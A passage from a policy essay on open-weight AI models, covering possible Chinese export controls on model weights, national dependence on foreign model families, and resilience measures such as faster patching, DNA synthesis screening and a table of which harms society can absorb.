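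China could also stop the supply. In July 2026 its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and one option was to bar public release (CNAS, 2026). Beijing announced draft export controls in October, and CNAS examined them in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) judged that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so. Cheung and Wang had already expected China to adopt a tiered system, releasing basic models freely, reviewing the most advanced ones and keeping the most sensitive at home.

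If new releases stopped, downloaded models would keep working, so countries that use them would fall behind gradually. A country whose best model is five months behind the closed ones would be about 17 months behind after a year. Sharma argues that these countries depend on the next release, and contrasts a ministry that can switch to an American model within a quarter with one whose tools and engineers all depend on a Chinese family of models.

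Southeast Asia's main regional models are built on both American and Chinese models, a hedge against depending on either country. But access to a model's weights does not by itself make a country independent. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI service that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. A country that wants independence also needs computers it controls, its own test data and staff who can replace one model with another. The Centre for Future Generations adds that such a country needs to invest in safety and in preparing society for misuse.

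### Resilience

Resilience policy aims to limit what criminals can do with a capable model, on the assumption that some of them will have one. Unlike duties on hosts, it works against a gang running the model on its own computers in a warehouse, because the gang still has to get into a hospital's network to attack it. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai counts such preparation in favour of releasing a model, but someone has to fund the preparation first.

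Faster patching is the clearest case. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to provide security updates, normally for at least five years, but hospitals still have to install them. In the earlier example of a flaw in hospital software, the last hospital was safe on day 155, after 45 days of installation. Cutting installation to ten days would make it safe by day 120, just before an open-weight model with a four-month lag could exploit the flaw. Governments could pay for the staff and spare equipment this requires.

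Defenders also need models as good as the attackers', as Nvidia and the other signatories of the July letter insisted. Some hospitals and volunteer programmers don't qualify for a company's restricted programme, and a government could fund their access to such models and the staff to act on the results.

In biology, the equivalent is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The supplier compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. A 2024 US framework directed federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that do this, but it didn't cover privately funded buyers. An attacker needs to find only one supplier that doesn't screen, or could split an order among several that don't share records. Screening therefore works much better as a legal duty on every supplier, with a shared record of suspicious orders. Screening would apply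 even to someone who had planned everything with a private model.

#### What society can absorb

Societies can recover from some harms and learn from them. Suppose the first attack of some kind costs $10 million, and the response to each attack makes the next one 40% less costly. However many attacks follow, the total cannot exceed

$$\frac{10}{1-0.6} = 25$$

million dollars. The calculation is no comfort if society cannot bear even the first attack.

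| Harm | What limits it | Can society absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software that updates itself | Fast repairs and good backups | Mostly |
| Attacks on old control systems, such as a water utility's | Disconnection from the internet, manual controls, replacement | Partly, because replacement takes years |
| Fraud | Email filters, payment delays, refunds | Mostly, though some victims lose savings for good |
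| Sexual images made without consent | Quick removal and prosecution | Poorly, because copies persist and the victim can't undo the exposure |
| An engineered pandemic | DNA screening, disease monitoring, vaccines | No, because millions could die before a vaccine arrives |

Screening can make a pandemic less likely, but its value depends on how many people can try to cause one. If checks stop 95% of attempts and two people have the necessary skill and intent, the expected number who get through is 0.1. If a model gave 40 people the skill, the expected number would be two. No plausible improvement in vaccines would make that acceptable, so a government would have to prevent anyone from publishing such a model's weights.
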